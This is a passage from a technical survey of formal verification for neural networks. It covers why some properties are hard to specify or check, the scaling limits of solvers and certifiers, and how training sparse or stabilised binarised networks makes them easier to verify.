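Some applications have clear requirements. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a network that advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft. The engineers wrote down nine properties for this network. One is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A solver can check this property because it refers only to measured distances, angles and speeds.

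Nobody can write down "recognises a 0 for the right reason" in the same way. A formula that specified exactly which images show a 0 would itself be a perfect classifier, so there would be no need to train one. A verifier can still refute the claim. In Shi and colleagues' network, for example, three white pixels were enough to determine the answer, which nobody would accept as a good reason. But a network that passed this check might fail another that nobody had thought of, so passing any number of checks wouldn't prove the claim.

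A formal statement may also be stricter than what people want. Wurm considers the requirement that a network's output must not depend at all on certain private inputs. A trained network will usually fail this requirement if the private inputs are correlated with anything in its training data, though often by an amount too small to matter. Users normally want only that the output should not depend *appreciably* on those inputs. Wurm places this weaker property one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes, so it is harder to check.

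### Properties blocked by size

Other properties are well defined but take too much computation to check. The hardest for a compiler are claims about every possible input. Zhang and colleagues checked such claims for fully connected binarised networks with up to 36 inputs, and Shi and colleagues reached 256 inputs by using small filters. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels takes 6,272 binary variables. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 17,000 for its input alone, and its billions of weights aren't restricted to two values. Nothing in the measured results suggests that a decision diagram of such a model could be built.

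Truly continuous inputs have no finite list of instances, but other verifiers can still answer yes/no questions about a region by reasoning about which neurons are active. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual comparison of such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that verifying a single instance can take several days.

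Methods that can leave some inputs undecided scale to much larger models. Murray notes that researchers have recently applied certifiers based on sensitivity limits to models with billions of parameters. These certifiers may fail to certify an input that is robust, and they don't count counterexamples or list the features that matter. Someone with a large model therefore realistically has to accept a weaker guarantee or switch to a smaller model.

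### Training networks that are easier to verify

Several groups argue that developers should choose the smaller or simpler model from the start. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, give the strongest evidence that this need not reduce accuracy much. They trained binarised networks with four hidden layers and set a weight to zero whenever its underlying real value was close to zero. In some versions they added an *L1 penalty*, which pushes weights towards zero. In others they *stabilised* neurons by rewarding the network during training when a neuron's output stayed the same under small changes to the image. The solver can then treat that output as fixed.

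| Training method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Digits on photographic backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5%, 623,000 weights | 82.1%, 623,000 | 74.3%, 623,000 |
| Sparse | 96.4%, 32,000 | 84.1%, 37,000 | 78.2%, 41,000 |
| Sparse with L1 penalty | 96.0%, 20,000 | 83.7%, 35,000 | 78.4%, 36,000 |
| Sparse with L1 penalty, stabilised | 95.2%, 20,000 | 82.9%, 37,000 | 80.0%, 34,000 |

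The percentages are test accuracies, and the other figures are counts of nonzero weights. Removing about 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point on plain digits and raised it on the other two datasets. The ordinary networks were too large to verify, mostly because the program ran out of memory while writing the formula. For the sparse networks, the solver settled at least 95% of the robustness problems within 100 seconds in all but one case. An approximate counter finished within ten minutes on 70% to 100% of the images known to be vulnerable, depending on the network.

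A network that is easier to verify isn't necessarily safer. Stabilising neurons made the solver three to six times faster, but on plain digits it also made the network with the L1 penalty easier to attack. When each pixel could change by up to five grey levels, the number of vulnerable images rose from 13 to 43 out of 100.

The loss of accuracy is larger on harder images. Even at its weakest setting, Jia and Rinard's penalty on high neuron thresholds cut the average solving time on colour photographs from 206 seconds to 0.010 seconds, but accuracy fell from 53.9% to 40.8%. Part of that loss may have been a trade for robustness, because accuracy under a standard attack rose from 15.3% to 27.1%. Binarising a network also lowers accuracy. When Jia and Rinard trained for robustness to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, their larger binarised network classified 47.4% of the photographs correctly,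 compared with 61.4% for a real-valued network of the same shape. On digits, with changes of up to 0.1, the gap was smaller, with 97.5% correct for the binarised network and 99.0% for the real-valued one.

Both groups measured how these training methods help solvers, not diagram compilers. Sparse weights should help a compiler too, because a neuron with fewer inputs has a smaller diagram. But sparse weights don't necessarily reduce the number of inputs to the whole network, so for compiling diagrams, the evidence so far better supports using small filters that hardly overlap.

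A developer who needs only one property can sometimes build it into the model. If a network of step neurons has no negative weights, turning on an input can never lower any neuron's total, so the network is monotone in every feature and proving this takes no search. Regulators may require monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, and Wurm considers designs of this kind a reasonable response to the difficulty of checking it afterwards. However, such a network can't learn a pattern in which a feature sometimes counts in favour of an answer and sometimes against it, so it will be less accurate if the data contain one.
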